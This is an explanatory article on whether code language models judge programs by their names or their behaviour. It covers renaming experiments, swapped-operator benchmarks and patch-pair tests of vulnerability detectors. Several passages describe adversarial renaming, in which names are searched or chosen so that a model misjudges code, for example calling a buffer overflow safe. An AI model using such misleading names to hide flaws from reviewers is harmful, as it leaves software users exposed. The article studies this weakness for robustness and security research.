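# Do Code Models Read Programs or Names? Surface Cues, Security Benchmarks and Testing Before Release

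## What are lexical cues in code, and why do they matter for security?

Large language models learn from large collections of text, including source code, to predict what text comes next. Developers and security teams now use them to search software for flaws, write new code and repair faulty code. Each of these tasks depends on working out what a program does when it runs. Much of a source file doesn't affect this, including the names programmers choose, their comments and the spacing. A model that relies on these features may give a different answer when a variable is renamed, even though the program behaves the same, and may therefore miss a security flaw.

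### What the machine runs and what people read

*A Survey of Machine Learning for Big Code and Naturalness* (Allamanis, Barr and colleagues, 2017) describes two channels in source code, one for the computer that executes it and one for the people who read and change it.

Identifiers, the names programmers choose for variables, functions and types, make up most of the human channel. According to the survey, they account for almost 70% of all characters in code. Comments are notes in ordinary language, which the compiler (the program that turns source code into machine instructions) skips. Layout covers indentation, line breaks and the order of functions in a file. A lexical cue is information that comes from the words in code, such as identifiers and comments, rather than from what the code does when it runs.

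The computer's channel consists of operations and the connections between them. Control flow is the order in which instructions run, including which branch a program takes and how often a loop repeats. Data flow is the route a value takes from where it enters the program or is computed to where it is used. Together, the operations and their connections determine the program's semantics, which is what the program does when it runs, including its outputs and its effects on the outside world. Renaming a variable everywhere it occurs normally leaves the semantics unchanged, so programmers call it a semantics-preserving edit. In some cases, though, layout and names do affect what a program does. In Python, indentation determines which statements belong to a loop, and some programs look up functions by name while running, so a careless renaming breaks them.

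### One flaw under three sets of names

The following C code sets aside an array (a row of numbered storage slots) for ten scores. The function should set every score to zero.

```c
int scores[10];

void reset_scores(void) {
    for (int player = 0; player <= 10; player++) {
        scores[player] = 0;
    }
}
```

C numbers the slots of an array from 0, so the ten slots are 0 to 9. The condition `player <= 10` lets the counter reach 10. The loop therefore runs eleven times, and on its last pass it writes a zero into the memory just past the end of the array, where the program may be keeping something else. Replacing `<=` with `<` repairs it. Here is the same code with neutral names:

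```c
int a[10];

void f(void) {
    for (int i = 0; i <= 10; i++) {
        a[i] = 0;
    }
}
```

And here it is with names that suggest somebody has already checked the bounds:

```c
int bounded_buffer[10];

void clear_within_bounds(void) {
    for (int safe_index = 0; safe_index <= 10; safe_index++) {
        bounded_buffer[safe_index] = 0;
    }
}
```

A compiler produces the same instructions from each version. To find the flaw, a reader has to notice that the array has ten slots, work out that the counter reaches 10, and conclude that slot 10 does not exist. None of these steps depends on the words the programmer chose.

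Security specialists call this an off-by-one error. An almost identical loop, which fills an array of sixty characters, is one of the examples in *CWE-193*, the entry for this error in a public catalogue maintained by MITRE, an American non-profit research organisation. The entry lists crashes and corrupted data among the consequences. In some cases, an attacker can use the stray write to run their own commands.

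### Why names are usually good evidence

Careful readers of code use names. A function called `reset_scores` nearly always resets some scores, and a reader who worked that out from the loop each time would get through very little code. Allamanis and colleagues generalise this point in their naturalness hypothesis. They argue that large bodies of code have statistical patterns like those of ordinary language because programming is a form of human communication, and that tools can exploit these patterns. Programmers prefer familiar, conventional code because it is easier to understand and maintain, and this preference makes the next piece of code easier to predict.

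*Studying the Difference Between Natural and Programming Language Corpora* (2018) found code to be about 8 to 16 times more predictable than English, measured by perplexity, which is roughly the number of equally likely continuations a statistical model has to choose between. Rigid grammar does not explain all of this regularity, because the code became even more repetitive when the researchers removed the purely syntactic markers.

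Predictability can also help locate bugs. In bug fixes from ten Java projects, *On the "Naturalness" of Buggy Code* (2015) found that lines with bugs tended to be less predictable to a language model than other code. Inspecting the least predictable lines first was about as efficient as following the warnings of two established bug-finding tools. The array example may well fit this pattern, since programmers write `<` in such loops far more often than `<=`. A model could flag the loop just because `<=` is unusual there, without comparing the counter with the length of the array. It would then also flag the same loop over an array of eleven slots, where the loop is correct.

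Models benefit from good names as people do. *What Makes In-Context Examples Effective for Code Generation?* (2025) reports that sample code in a prompt helps mainly when its identifiers are meaningful, although very wordy names may distract the model.

Names become a problem when they are an unreliable guide to what the code does. Some code has poor names, often enough that *Neural Variable Name Repair* (2025) trained a model to replace them in C++ programs. Compiled software usually keeps few or none of its variable names, so an analyst who decompiles it (reconstructs source code from machine instructions) gets placeholders or guesses. An attacker can also deliberately choose misleading names.

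Names can also mislead unintentionally, and they can mislead people as well as models. *Considerations and Pitfalls in Controlled Experiments on Code Comprehension* (Feitelson, 2021) describes an experiment in which Feitelson and Avidan showed programmers six real functions from utility libraries, either as written or with the variables renamed a, b, c and so on. For three of the functions, the original names made no significant difference to the time people needed. Several participants made mistakes, all while reading versions with the original names. The developers who wrote the functions presumably thought their names were fine. Six functions are a small sample, but the result shows that a real name can be worse than a single letter.

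### Shortcuts

Machine-learning researchers use the term "shortcut learning" when a model relies on a feature that usually accompanies the right answer. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) defines shortcuts as decision rules that do well on standard tests but fail under more demanding conditions. In one of its examples, an image classifier recognises cows on grassland but misses them on a beach, because grass had been a good predictor of "cow". Another classifier detected pneumonia in X-ray scans from several hospitals but did surprisingly badly on scans from new ones. It had learned to identify each scan's hospital, partly from a metal token visible in the picture, and combined this with the hospital's pneumonia rate.

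An ordinary test set cannot reveal this kind of rule. Developers usually split one collection of examples at random into training and test sets, so grass predicts cows equally well in both. Distinguishing the shortcut from the intended rule requires examples where they give different answers, such as a cow on sand. For code, that means a program whose names suggest something different from what it does, like the last version of the array function.

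Here, a shortcut is a feature that predicts the right answer in the test data but is not what makes the answer right. Whether a function's name is a shortcut depends on the question. The name is legitimate evidence of what the programmer meant the function to do. But it doesn't determine whether the function writes past the end of an array, so relying on it to answer that question is a shortcut, however often the answer is right.

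### Using names, missing them, and following them against the code

Studies of names in code report three findings that are easy to confuse: that a model uses names, that it loses accuracy without them, and that it follows them even when they contradict what the code does.

Models clearly use names when they read code. In *When Names Disappear*, Le, Pham and colleagues (2025) asked GPT-4o to summarise a Python class that implements the game Minesweeper. With the original names, the summary identified the game. After the names were replaced, GPT-4o described updates to a grid line by line and never mentioned Minesweeper. Across all the classes tested, its summary score fell from 87.3 to 58.7 out of 100. On solutions to programming contests, where variable names tend to be only one or two letters long, the score fell only from 73.4 to 70.1. Any reader who lost useful information would be expected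 to do worse, so these drops are not evidence of a fault.

Le and colleagues also had models predict the exact output of a program, which depends only on its semantics, so the names should not matter. When placeholders such as `var1` replaced the names in 37 complex classes, first-attempt accuracy fell from 76.6% to 70.2% for GPT-4o and from 92.6% to 86.4% for Qwen3-Coder 480B, but rose from 81.1% to 83.4% for Llama 4 Maverick. The effect therefore varies by model, and 37 classes are too few to measure it very precisely.

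It is also unclear what causes such a loss. Memorization is one possible cause. Given new inputs for the contest programs, Llama 4 Maverick still produced the old, published output for nine of them under the original names, but for only five or three once the names had changed. Odd-looking text may be another cause. DeepSeek V3 fell from 90.0% to 69.3% when strings of nearly indistinguishable characters replaced the names, but only to 88.8% with names that implied the wrong behaviour. If false meanings were the main problem, the misleading names should have caused the larger drop.

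To show that a model follows names when they conflict with the code, researchers have to look at which errors it makes as well as how many. Suppose a function named `compute_max` adds up numbers. A model that answers with the largest number has followed the name, while one that gets the sum slightly wrong has only made a slip, but an accuracy score counts both as one error. Shen, Xi and colleagues (2026) build this check into their renaming study, Face/Off. Le and colleagues tested four models from 2024 and 2025, but a newer model has also been misled by names. *Poisoned Identifiers Survive LLM Deobfuscation* (2026) found that Claude Opus 4.6 kept plausible but wrong names when reconstructing deliberately obscured code.

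This difference matters a lot for security. A model that uses names without depending on them may still report the flaw in all three versions of the array function. A model that depends on names may miss the flaw in `f`, which is mostly a problem for people who work with decompiled or badly named software. A model that follows names even when they contradict the code may classify `clear_within_bounds` as safe, which gives whoever picks the names some control over the result.

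### Finding, writing and repairing

The risk takes a different form in each of the three jobs. A vulnerability detector is a model or tool that judges whether code contains a security flaw. *AI-Based Software Vulnerability Detection* (Shimmi, Okhravi and Rahimi, 2025), a review of 98 papers from 2018 to 2023, found that some detectors give a yes or no for a whole function, while others point to a particular statement or name the type of flaw. A reassuring name may keep a detector from flagging a flaw. A model that writes code may call an existing function named `sanitize_input` to remove dangerous input, whatever the function really does. A model that repairs code may edit the place where the names suggest trouble and leave the cause unchanged. Code agents, which are language models that work on a codebase over many steps with tools such as search, a compiler and tests, may do all three jobs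 in one session. Unlike a model that only reads code, an agent can also run it. If an agent runs the array function under a memory checker, the checker can report the stray write whatever the variables are called.

Researchers take their vocabulary for flaws, and much of their test data, from two public catalogues. The CVE Program (Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures) assigns a number to each publicly disclosed vulnerability, through more than 400 partner organisations in 40 countries. The Common Weakness Enumeration (CWE) lists types of mistake. MITRE's *About CWE* defines a weakness as a condition that could, in certain circumstances, contribute to a vulnerability, and its *CWE List Version 5.0* contains 956 weaknesses. If the array function shipped in a product and somebody reported the flaw, the flaw would receive a CVE number, and its record could point to CWE-193, off-by-one error,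 or to CWE-787, out-of-bounds write. CWE-787 ranks fifth in MITRE's *2025 CWE Top 25 Most Dangerous Software Weaknesses*, which is based on 39,080 CVE records.

The CVE catalogue is growing fast. *Cyber vulnerabilities*, from the research group Epoch AI, counts 17,223 records published in November 2026, up from 3,009 in November 2025, though that was a low month and the next one brought 5,432. Epoch AI notes that a large jump coincided with the announcement in April 2026 of Claude Mythos Preview, a model that Anthropic described as able to find vulnerabilities on its own. Changes in reporting practice also affect these counts, which are based on when records were published, not when the flaws were discovered. Somebody still has to sort real flaws from false alarms at this volume, so it matters both when a detector misses a flaw and when it flags safe code.

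### Counting a detector's errors

Four measures describe those errors. Suppose a detector examines 1,000 functions, of which 50 contain a flaw:

| | Detector reports a flaw | Detector reports no flaw | Total |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Flawed functions | 40 | 10 | 50 |
| Safe functions | 95 | 855 | 950 |

Recall is the share of real flaws that the detector reports, here 40 of 50, or 80%. The false-positive rate is the share of safe code that it wrongly reports as flawed, here 95 of 950, or 10%. Precision is the share of its reports that are real flaws. Here 40 of its 135 reports were right, so precision is about 30%, and a developer checking every report will find more than two false alarms for every real flaw. The F1 score is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall), which is low if either of them is low. For this detector it is about 43%.

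Precision and F1 depend heavily on how common flaws are in the test. If the same detector checks 500 flawed and 500 safe functions with the same recall and false-positive rate, it makes 400 correct reports and 50 false ones. Precision rises to 89% and F1 to 84%, although the detector is no better than before. Plain accuracy, the share of all verdicts that are right, can mislead even more. On the original 1,000 functions, a tool that never reports a flaw would still be 95% accurate.

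Recall and false-positive rate also have to be read together when names change. If reassuring names make a detector report fewer flaws in both vulnerable and safe code, both rates fall, and someone who looked only at the false-positive rate would see an improvement. Some benchmarks therefore test detectors on patch pairs, each made up of a vulnerable function and its fixed version, such as the loop with `<=` and the loop with `<`.

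## How much does a model's reading of code change when only the names change?

Renaming can barely change a model's score or cut it by more than half. The size of the effect depends on the model, the new names, and whether the code still contains all the information the task requires without the original names.

Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would this change your answer?*, found a clear case while searching a large set of mostly real user prompts for unexpected answers. One prompt asked a model to explain an animation script that included this JavaScript function:

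```javascript
function randomNum(max, min) {
    return Math.floor(Math.random() * max) + min;
}
```

`Math.random()` returns a fraction from 0 up to but not including 1, and `Math.floor` rounds down. So `randomNum(10, 2)` picks a whole number from 0 to 9 and adds 2, which gives 2 to 11, and `max` is not the maximum despite its name. Gemma 3 27B, an open model that Google released in 2025, misstated the range in 26 of 30 answers, for example as 2 to 9. With the parameters renamed `a` and `b`, it made the mistake in only 1 of 30. The names `upper` and `lower` also triggered the error, but `multiplier` and `offset` did not. The model could evidently do the arithmetic, but it usually got the range wrong when the names were misleading.

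### Early renaming tests

Researchers have used renaming to test code models since about 2020. Much of the early work consisted of attacks, in which a program tries many replacement names and keeps one that changes the model's answer. In 2025, Wen, Hu and colleagues compared such methods in *Variable Renaming-Based Adversarial Test Generation for Code Model*. In one of their examples, renaming a single variable in a Java program changed a model's answer about which programming problem the code solves. Most of these attacks targeted small models such as CodeBERT, from 2020.

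*Do LMs Know What Variables Do?* (2026) reviews how research on this question developed. By 2022, researchers had found that even plausible new names caused models to fail, and that training on renamed examples made models more robust. By 2023, they were treating names as both useful information and a source of shortcuts. That year, Barone and colleagues tested models on Python programs with swapped function names and summed up the result in their title, *The larger they are, the harder they fail*.

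An attack proves that a harmful name exists, but it is weak evidence of how much naming matters in general, because a search through a hundred candidate names will find more failures than a search through two. To measure how sensitive a model is to names, researchers have to choose the new names by a fixed rule, without looking at the model's answers first. Shen and colleagues do this in their September 2026 study, Face/Off.

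### How Face/Off keeps behaviour fixed

Face/Off presents the same program under four naming conditions:

- Original: the names the programmer chose.
- Perturbative: names with a similar meaning.
- Anonymous: placeholders such as `func0` and `var1`.
- Confusing: names borrowed from another, randomly chosen program and assigned by type and order of appearance.

To keep behaviour the same, Shen and colleagues rename only identifiers defined in the snippet, not outside functions, and change every occurrence together. They exclude cases where a program looks something up by name while running. They then check that the two versions' syntax trees, which show the grammatical structure of the code, are identical except for the new names.

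The study covers four tasks. In matching, a model receives a function and a short description and predicts whether they belong together. In code search, it ranks many functions by how well they fit a description. In summarisation, it describes a function in one sentence. In completion, it receives the first lines of a function, but not the description of the problem, and writes the rest. The researchers then run unit tests on the result.

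All the models date from 2024 or earlier, so the scores can't be read as estimates for current models. GPT-3.5-turbo, GPT-4o-mini, Llama 3 70B and DeepSeek-Coder-V2 are general chat or coding models. The others are CodeBERT and similar small models, which the researchers fine-tuned (trained further) for each task, and an OpenAI model that turns text into numbers for searching.

### What renaming did to the scores

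Half of the descriptions in the matching task were wrong, so guessing would give 50%. Every model did worse as the names became less informative, and worst with borrowed names:

| Accuracy in matching (%) | Original | Similar names | Placeholders | Borrowed names |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 78.3 | 71.5 | 67.6 | 57.2 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 88.3 | 84.7 | 79.7 | 67.9 |
| Llama 3 70B | 94.0 | 91.8 | 87.6 | 70.6 |
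| DeepSeek-Coder-V2 | 90.5 | 86.6 | 85.3 | 73.1 |

(The paper also gives 71.5% for GPT-3.5-turbo with placeholders, in other tables. Borrowed names are clearly the worst condition either way.)

Models' success rates fall by 17 to 23 percentage points when code is given borrowed names but behaves the same. Most of the drop comes from models rejecting correct descriptions of the code. GPT-3.5-turbo accepted 57% of correct descriptions under the original names but only 15% under borrowed ones, and it rejected nearly all the wrong descriptions in both cases.

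GPT-3.5-turbo seems to have been fragile in other ways too. In a control experiment that kept the original names but inserted code with no effect on the result, its accuracy fell from 78.3% to 64.0%. The other three models lost less than one point each, so their larger drops after renaming are better evidence about names in particular.

Performance fell even more on code search. The researchers measured it by mean reciprocal rank, which gives each query 1 if the right function comes first, 1/2 if second, 1/3 if third, and so on, then averages these scores. Multiplied by 100, CodeBERT's average fell from 93.1 to 72.8 with placeholders and to 37.1 with borrowed names. The average for OpenAI's search model fell from 91.5 to 72.2 with placeholders and to 47.2 with borrowed names.

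Summaries also got worse for every model, but the scores are harder to interpret because they measure how many words appear in the same order in both the summary and a reference text. In a separate experiment, Shen and colleagues shuffled all the words and symbols of each program into random order. GPT-3.5-turbo scored 15.0 on this scrambled code, about the same as on intact code with placeholders. A model can evidently get much of its score by inferring the topic from individual words, and renaming removes those words.

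### Do the mistakes follow the borrowed names?

Shen and colleagues changed the matching task to test whether the borrowed names actively misled the models. Each model now had to choose between a program's true description and the description of the program that had supplied its borrowed names.

Llama 3 70B chose the correct description 98.6% of the time with both the original names and placeholders, so it could choose correctly from the code alone. With borrowed names, its accuracy fell to 73.3%, meaning it chose the other program's description more than a quarter of the time. GPT-4o-mini and DeepSeek-Coder-V2 fell from 99.0% to 76.1% and 78.7% respectively with borrowed names, but placeholders barely lowered their accuracy. GPT-3.5-turbo fell from 92.8% to 81.4% with placeholders and to 52.4% with borrowed names.

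This is the best evidence in the study that models follow names even when the code contradicts them. It also limits the claim, because under borrowed names models still preferred the true description more often than the false one, and none fell below 50%.

An example from the completion task shows what such an error looks like. The original function calculates the mean absolute deviation, which is the average distance of a set of numbers from their mean. Its first line computes the mean. After renaming, the function was called `even_odd_count` and the line read:

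```python
even_count = sum(num) / len(num)
```

The line still computes a mean, but GPT-3.5-turbo continued with code that counted the even and odd numbers and returned the difference between the counts. It had completed the function correctly with the original names and with placeholders. This is one selected case, so it doesn't show how often such errors happen. Across the summarisation task, though, summaries of code with borrowed names were closest to the true description but resembled the description of the program the names came from more than an unrelated one.

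Function names seem to have the most influence. Replacing one identifier per program degraded the summaries most when it was the function's name, even though that name appeared only about once on average.

### When the code contains the answer

On the completion task, however, all four models did better with placeholders than with names of similar meaning. DeepSeek-Coder-V2 solved 89.4% of the problems with placeholders, more than the 86.2% it solved with the original names. Shen and colleagues suspect that a near-synonym has its own associations, while a placeholder is merely uninformative, but they didn't test this. Every model still did worst with borrowed names, which cut DeepSeek-Coder-V2's result to 57.5%.

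Names mattered least when the surrounding code was enough to answer the question. The researchers selected 317 variables whose type (text, whole number, list and so on) a reader can work out from nearby operations. For instance, a variable that the program sets to an empty list is clearly a list, whatever its name. GPT-3.5-turbo, GPT-4o-mini and Llama 3.1 70B picked each variable's type from 15 options. Replacing the original names with placeholders or misleading names changed accuracy by between −3.2 and +2.2 points, and none of these differences was statistically significant. GPT-4o-mini did better with misleading names (84.9%) than with placeholders (79.5%).

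This control makes it hard to argue that names always override the code. However, it was an easier test, with many simple types, and the researchers renamed only the one variable. In the main tasks they renamed everything the snippet defined, so some of the difference may come from the milder change.

In Le and colleagues' output-prediction tests on 96 programming-contest solutions, misleading names lowered the scores of two of the four models less than placeholders did. GPT-4o fell from 82.9% to 75.5% with placeholders and to 82.3% with misleading names. Llama 4 Maverick fell from 80.2% to 65.3% with placeholders and to 75.5% with misleading names.

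Removing names can even prevent some mistakes. *Combining Static Code Analysis and Large Language Models Improves Correctness and Performance* (2026) tested how well models recognise known algorithms in source code. Random names lowered recall by 4 to 5 points but raised precision by 5 points for a GPT model, 12 for Llama and 17 for Mixtral. The models raised fewer false alarms, perhaps because the code no longer contained names that wrongly suggested an algorithm.

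Code search performance also depends on what information remains. *CLARC* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) introduces a benchmark of 1,245 pairs of descriptions and C or C++ functions from 45 GitHub projects. A language model wrote the descriptions and was told to avoid the identifiers in the code. This seems to have worked, since a search method that only matches words did very badly.

For functions that rely only on the standard library, Voyage-code-3, a specialised search model from late 2024, had a mean reciprocal rank of 86.9 with the original names, 84.2 with placeholders and 80.7 with random names. For functions that use types defined by the project, its score fell much further, from 92.1 to 77.2 with placeholders and 69.4 with random names. OpenAI's general-purpose search model dropped from 81.7 to 37.1 and 27.6 on the same functions. The name of a project's own type may be the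 function's only hint about what the type contains, so part of this loss reflects missing information rather than a failure to read the code.

### Warnings and retraining help only partly

Shen and colleagues tried two ways of prompting models to rely less on names. In the first, they showed the models examples of renamed code with correct answers. In the second, they warned the models that names might have been altered and asked them to substitute placeholders before answering. Several summarisation scores under borrowed names improved, and scores on the original code hardly changed, but neither method nor the two together closed the gap.

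For the small models, the researchers changed the training data instead. Fine-tuning CodeBERT on code with placeholder names raised its summarisation score under borrowed names from 9.8 to 13.8, but lowered its score on original code from 19.5 to 18.5. Two other small models showed the same trade-off. Training on an equal mix of original and placeholder code preserved more of the performance on original code but helped less against borrowed names. The researchers didn't train any model directly on misleading names.

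Wang and colleagues also found that retraining could lower a model's score. On functions with project-defined types, fine-tuning on placeholder code raised the older search model CodeT5+ from 15.7 to 38.7 when the names were placeholders, though it still scored 60.6 with the original names. The same fine-tuning lowered the placeholder-code score of OASIS, a stronger model already trained for robustness, from 68.9 to 53.3. Both experiments used small models and simple training methods, so they don't show what a large developer could achieve by including renamed code throughout training.

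### Do newer models still depend on names?

Results for newer models differ widely. *How Robustly do LLMs Understand Execution Semantics?* (Spiess, Devanbu and Barr, 2026) tested 14 models on predicting the output of short Python functions from CRUXEval, a public benchmark. The study replaced all the identifiers with common names from other Python projects, which were familiar but usually irrelevant to the function.

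Gemini 3 Pro's score barely changed, from 99.2% to 98.4%. GPT-5 Nano fell from 97.2% to 93.9%, and most of the smaller open models lost only a few points. GPT-5.2, released in December 2025, fell from 99.2% to 75.8%.

GPT-5.2's drop may not come from dependence on names, because almost any change in the same study brought its score down to between 76% and 80%. The model scored 76.4% when the researchers kept the names and rearranged the code without changing its behaviour, and 79.6% when they kept the code and changed only the inputs. It scored 76.2% on the original programs and inputs when the prompt included extra instructions about types and errors. The 99% may therefore be the unusual figure, and it could partly reflect memorised answers to a public benchmark. Spiess and colleagues used the default settings of each company's interface, so the scores may also understate what GPT-5.2 can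 do when it reasons for longer.

*Do Machines Struggle Where Humans Do?* (Le, Nguyen and Nguyen, 2026) compares models with 50 computer science students who had attempted the same 20 output-prediction problems in an earlier experiment. Neutral names made almost no difference to the two best models, both small reasoning models from 2025, but misleading names lowered one model's accuracy from 63.8% to 51.8% and the other's from 45.0% to 34.2%. The students' accuracy hardly changed, going from 40.5% to 38.0%. The most experienced group improved from 40.5% to 55.6%, although the groups were small and these were undergraduates who had rated their own experience. The comparison shows that a careful reader can cope with misleading names, but the models tested were much weaker than those now in use.

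None of these experiments let a model run the code, as security agents can.

### When a plus sign means minus

Renaming changes a program's text without changing what the program does. *LLMs Lean on Priors, Not Programming Language Semantics* (Thimmaiah, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tests the reverse, keeping each program's text and changing what its symbols mean. Its benchmark, PLSemanticsBench, uses a small language based on C. The prompt contains a program and a complete set of formal rules for running it, and the model has to work out the final value of every variable.

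In one version, familiar operators trade meanings. The symbol `+` now subtracts and `-` adds, while `>` means "less than" and `<` means "greater than". A short program shows what this requires:

```c
x = 7;
y = x + 3;
if (y > 5) { y = y - 1; } else { y = y + 1; }
```

Under the ordinary rules, `y` becomes 10. Since 10 is greater than 5, the program subtracts 1 and finishes with 9. Under the swapped rules, `x + 3` means 7 minus 3, so `y` becomes 4. The condition is now true because 4 is less than 5, and `y - 1` adds 1, so the correct answer is 5. A model that applied the ordinary rules would answer 9. One that swapped plus and minus but kept the usual meaning of `>` would take the other branch and answer 3.

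The researchers tested 11 models from 2024 and 2025. They first checked that the models could read the rules, by having them match individual rules to descriptions in English. Most scored close to 100%, and even the weakest results were around 80% to 90%. As a further comparison, the researchers replaced the operators and keywords with characters from a rare ancient script, which have no familiar meaning in code. These are some of the results on the simplest programs, which the researchers had adapted by hand from existing coding problems:

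| Correct final values (%) | Ordinary rules | Swapped operators | Unfamiliar symbols |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| GPT-4o-mini, reasoning step by step | 78 | 2 | 38 |
| DeepSeek-R1 distilled into Llama 70B | 88 | 2 | 58 |
| o3-mini | 100 | 41 | 84 |
| GPT-5-mini | 99 | 79 | 94 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 100 | 97 | 94 |

Thimmaiah and colleagues summarise the losses from changed rules and more complex programs as reaching 40 to 60 points, but the range across individual models is much wider. On these programs, swapping the operators lowered Gemini 2.5 Pro's score by 3 points or fewer but lowered some other models' scores by more than 80. But on long, computer-generated programs, swapping the operators lowered even Gemini's score from 69% to 26%.

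Of the models that reasoned before answering, most did far worse with swapped operators than with unfamiliar symbols. Both versions require the model to look up new rules, but only swapped operators have an old meaning that conflicts with those rules, so the old meaning seems to be the main obstacle.

With the ordinary rules, o3-mini and Gemini 2.5 Pro got every one of the simplest programs right, so their errors under the swapped rules don't show that they misunderstand ordinary code. In normal C, `+` between two numbers means addition, so relying on that meaning isn't a shortcut in the way that trusting a variable's name is. A person who had to read every plus as a minus would probably slip too. The size of the drop also depended heavily on how the rules were written. QwQ 32B, an open reasoning model, lost 27 points from the swap when the rules used one formal notation and 91 when they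 used another, though the programs were the same. At least some of the failures therefore come from trouble applying long, technical instructions.

The benchmark is more informative about code in which a local definition overrides a familiar meaning. Python and C++ let programmers redefine `+` for their own types, and in any language a function's name can overstate what the function does. If a project's `sanitize_input` only removes spaces, a model looking for security flaws has to go by that definition, no matter how common the usual meaning was in its training data.

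## Do vulnerability detectors recognise the flaw, or code that looks like flawed code?

Small language models trained to detect vulnerabilities can do well on a standard test yet give nearly the same verdict on a flawed function and its repaired version. They seem to have learned what kind of code tends to contain flaws, which helps in deciding where to look but doesn't establish that a flaw is there. Most of the evidence comes from models with about 8 billion parameters or fewer, so it doesn't show whether the largest current models do the same.

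### The patch-pair test

A standard test mixes flawed functions with safe functions from elsewhere. The two groups may differ in length, project and purpose, and a detector can use any of these differences to tell them apart. A patch pair, such as the array function before and after `<=` becomes `<`, removes most of them. The detector judges each version separately, so there are four possible outcomes:

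| Outcome | Verdict on the version with `<=` | Verdict on the version with `<` |
|---|---|---|
| Both right | Vulnerable | Safe |
| Both called vulnerable | Vulnerable | Vulnerable |
| Both called safe | Safe | Safe |
| Reversed | Safe | Vulnerable |

A detector that reacts to loops writing into arrays will label both versions vulnerable. One that labels each version at random with equal odds will put about a quarter of the pairs in each row.

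The outcomes are linked to recall and the false-positive rate. Recall covers the pairs in which the detector flags the flawed version, which are those it gets right and those it calls vulnerable twice. The false-positive rate covers the pairs in which it flags the repaired version, which are those it calls vulnerable twice and those it reverses. Subtracting one from the other cancels the pairs called vulnerable twice:

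recall − false-positive rate = share of pairs both right − share of pairs reversed

Suppose that out of 100 pairs, a detector labels both versions correctly in 10, calls both vulnerable in 80, calls both safe in 5 and reverses the labels in 5. Its recall is high, at 90%, but its false-positive rate is 85%. With only 5 percentage points between the two rates, the detector can barely tell the versions apart.

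A detector can label both the flawed and fixed versions of a function correctly without recognising the flaw. Many fixes add a check, so a model could learn that functions with more checks are usually safer without determining whether the added check is the right one. Some failures come from missing context, because some flaws are impossible to recognise without seeing the code that calls the function.

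### The same flaws with two kinds of safe code

*Do Fine-Tuned LLMs Understand Vulnerabilities?* (Huang, Sun and colleagues, 2026) uses patch pairs to study what models learn from fine-tuning. Its test framework, TrapEval, merges three public collections of C and C++ functions from open-source security fixes. TrapEval has two datasets with the same 24,747 vulnerable functions, to which the paired dataset adds 19,418 patched versions and the unpaired dataset 19,418 unrelated safe functions. A function and its fix are always either both in the training data or both in the test data.

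The study covers five open models: Qwen3-8B, Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, Llama 3.1 8B, DeepSeek-LLM 7B and DeepSeek-Coder 6.7B. All except Qwen3-8B date from 2024 or earlier. Huang and colleagues fine-tuned separate copies of each model on the two datasets, some to give only a verdict and others to write out their reasoning first. These are the results for Qwen3-8B without written reasoning:

| Safe code in training | Safe code in the test | Recall (%) | False-positive rate (%) | Gap (points) | F1 (%) |
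|---|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Unrelated | Unrelated | 84.4 | 22.8 | 61.6 | 83.7 |
| Patched | Patched | 72.4 | 62.5 | 9.9 | 66.1 |
| Unrelated | Patched | 97.5 | 94.4 | 3.1 | 72.7 |
| Patched | Unrelated | 77.1 | 74.9 | 2.2 | 65.9 |

The model looks like a useful detector when it has to distinguish flawed code from unrelated safe code, with an F1 score of 83.7%. The score falls to 66.1% when patched code replaces the unrelated code in both training and testing, although the flaws are the same.

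The result is clearest when a model trained on unrelated safe code judges pairs made up of a vulnerable function and its patched version. Qwen3-8B flagged 97.5% of the vulnerable functions and 94.4% of the patched ones, so it judged both versions correctly in at most about 5.6% of pairs. The other four models flagged between 94.4% and 95.2% of the patched functions.

Training on pairs did not solve the problem. It gave Qwen3-8B a gap of about 10 points on new pairs, but the model also flagged 75% of unrelated safe functions. Those functions should have been easier to classify for a model that had learned to recognise the flaws, because unrelated code differs from vulnerable code in more ways.

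The size of the patch also matters. In a further experiment with strictly matched pairs, Huang and colleagues grouped the pairs by CodeBLEU, a score for how similar two pieces of code are in wording, structure and data flow. For the most similar pairs, with a score above 0.95, Qwen3-8B's recall was only 7.6 points higher than its false-positive rate. For pairs scoring between 0.75 and 0.80, the gap was 28.2 points. So the model detected some fixes, mostly large ones. This is weak evidence of a shortcut, because small fixes are harder for human reviewers too, and the correlation between similarity and performance across individual cases was very weak (at most 0.074, where 1 is perfect).

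Wrong labels make all these results less certain. Huang and colleagues chose the three collections partly because earlier work put the accuracy of their labels above 50%, but many labels could still be wrong. If a developer changed a function during a security fix but the flaw was somewhere else, both versions may be equally safe, and a detector could match their labels only by luck.

### A score that flagging everything would match

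Because of the test's make-up, the model that flagged 94% of patched functions had a higher F1 score (72.7%) than the model that was better at telling the vulnerable and patched versions apart (66.1%).

About 56% of the functions in the paired dataset are vulnerable. A tool that flags every function without examining the code has 100% recall and 56% precision, so its F1 score is 2 × 0.56 × 1 ÷ (0.56 + 1), or about 72%. The published rates imply that about 57.2% of the functions in the test portion are vulnerable, which raises this score to 72.8%.

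In 1,000 functions with that mix, 572 would be vulnerable and 428 patched. Qwen3-8B would correctly flag about 557 and wrongly flag about 404. Flagging every function would catch the other 15 flaws but also raise 24 more false alarms, and would score a tenth of a point higher.

If a share *p* of the test functions is vulnerable, flagging every function gives an F1 score of 2*p* ÷ (1 + *p*). An F1 score is hard to interpret without this baseline, which takes seconds to compute. A score of 70% would be only slightly above the baseline of 67% on TrapEval's pairs, where half the functions are vulnerable, but far above the baseline of about 5% on a test where only one function in forty is vulnerable.

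### What written reasoning changed

To teach the models to reason, Huang and colleagues had a much stronger model, GPT-5.4, write a step-by-step explanation for every function. GPT-5.4 already had the correct label, the type of weakness and the developer's note on the change. The smaller models then learned to produce similar explanations from the code alone.

Models trained this way raised fewer false alarms on patched code. For Qwen3-8B trained on unrelated safe code, the false-positive rate fell from 94.4% to 59.7%. But recall fell by almost as much, from 97.5% to 63.4%, so the gap between the two rates grew only from 3.1 to 3.7 points. Across the five models, the gap ranged from 1.7 to 3.4 points without reasoning and from 3.3 to 5.9 points with it.

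Reasoning usually worsened the results of models trained on pairs. The gap shrank in four of the five, including Qwen3-8B, where it fell from 9.9 to 6.4 points. Huang and colleagues conclude that reasoning reduces reliance on surface patterns but does not remove it. The rates support a more modest interpretation, that reasoning mainly made the models less likely to report a flaw.

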